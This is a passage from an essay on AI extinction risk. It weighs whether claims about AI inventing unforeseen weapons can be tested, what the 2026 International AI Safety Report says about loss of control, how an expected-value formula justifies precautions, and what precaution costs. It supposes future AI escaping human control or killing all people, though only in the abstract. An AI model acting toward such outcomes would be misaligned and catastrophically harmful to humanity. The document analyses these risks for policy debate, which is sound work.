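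The 20 percent for unnamed routes also needs support. A beginner can predict that a chess champion will win without predicting a single move, but that prediction rests on a long record of games under the same rules. The chimpanzee comparison is a single case. It supports the idea that a more intelligent species can find methods a less intelligent one would never foresee, but it does not show that this happens quickly, because people took many thousands of years to build up the knowledge and tools that give them such power over chimpanzees.

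Advocates could make the claim easier to test by predicting earlier steps. Brown observes that when Musk says people will reach Mars in five to seven years, a listener can ask whether he has a suitable vehicle, a lander or a base. Someone who expects an AI to invent unforeseen weapons could likewise predict that, by a stated date, an AI will design a new laboratory instrument and direct its construction faster than human specialists could. If the prediction failed, that would count against the larger claim without disproving it.

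Asking only what AI could do in 2026 would not be a fair test. Russell said that his fears did not concern the systems of the time. The 2026 International AI Safety Report also found that those systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* reports that one contributor to MIT Technology Review saw no realistic pathway from existing AI to human extinction, while another was more cautious. Someone can agree with the first contributor about existing AI and still fear later systems.

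### Low probabilities and high stakes

How likely a disaster is and whether to guard against it are different questions. Most people who insure a house against fire do not expect it to burn down. A precaution is worth its cost if:

p × r × L > C

Here p is the chance of the disaster without the precaution, r is the fraction of that chance that the precaution removes, L is the loss, and C is the cost, in the same units as L. Suppose AI has a one in 1,000 chance of killing all 8.3 billion people, and a precaution would reduce that chance by a tenth. The precaution would save 830,000 lives on average. A person could support it and still be 99.9 percent sure that the disaster would not happen.

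This is the best defence of Roko's position, but it has a limit. If the chance were one in a billion, the same measure would save fewer than one life on average. Nobody can tell one in 1,000 from one in a billion by intuition, and anyone inventing a scenario can always make L larger. Without specific evidence that p isn't tiny, the formula would justify precautions against any invented catastrophe, including opposite ones. A working component, or a natural example such as an epidemic, is a reason to treat p as more than negligible.

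Researchers' public estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe cannot serve as specific evidence for feasibility. Axios lists estimates ranging from 10 percent to 99.99 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had put the chance between 10 and 20 percent, told CNN that anyone giving such a figure was "really just making a wild guess". The estimates do show that some well-informed people are worried. Policymakers do not need to know which figure is right if a measure would be worthwhile even at a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe.

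How much evidence is needed also depends on the decision. Anyone who claims that a molecular factory will work, or that it cannot, should give evidence, but an investor and a safety regulator can reasonably act differently on the same evidence. The investor loses money if the factory proves impossible, so it makes sense to wait for working parts. A regulator who waits for a complete working factory may have no time left to respond if it is dangerous. Xing wants laws to rest on a "chain of physical evidence" with measurable consequences. That is a good standard for deciding which materials or laboratories to control, but a government that waited for evidence of every link could never prepare for a new kind of danger.

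Precaution can also take money and attention from other problems. Prothom Alo reports the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from job losses and discrimination caused by AI, much as Jones and Nordmann complained about nanotechnology almost twenty years earlier. One of Jones's readers suggested that some people prepare for sudden change while others work on gradual change. This works best for cheap measures that help whether change is sudden or gradual. For example, laboratories that sell DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, which would also hinder human terrorists, and governments can keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. A long halt to AI development would be far more expensive and might delay cures, so its supporters need to show a higher chance of disaster, a larger reduction in that chance, or both.
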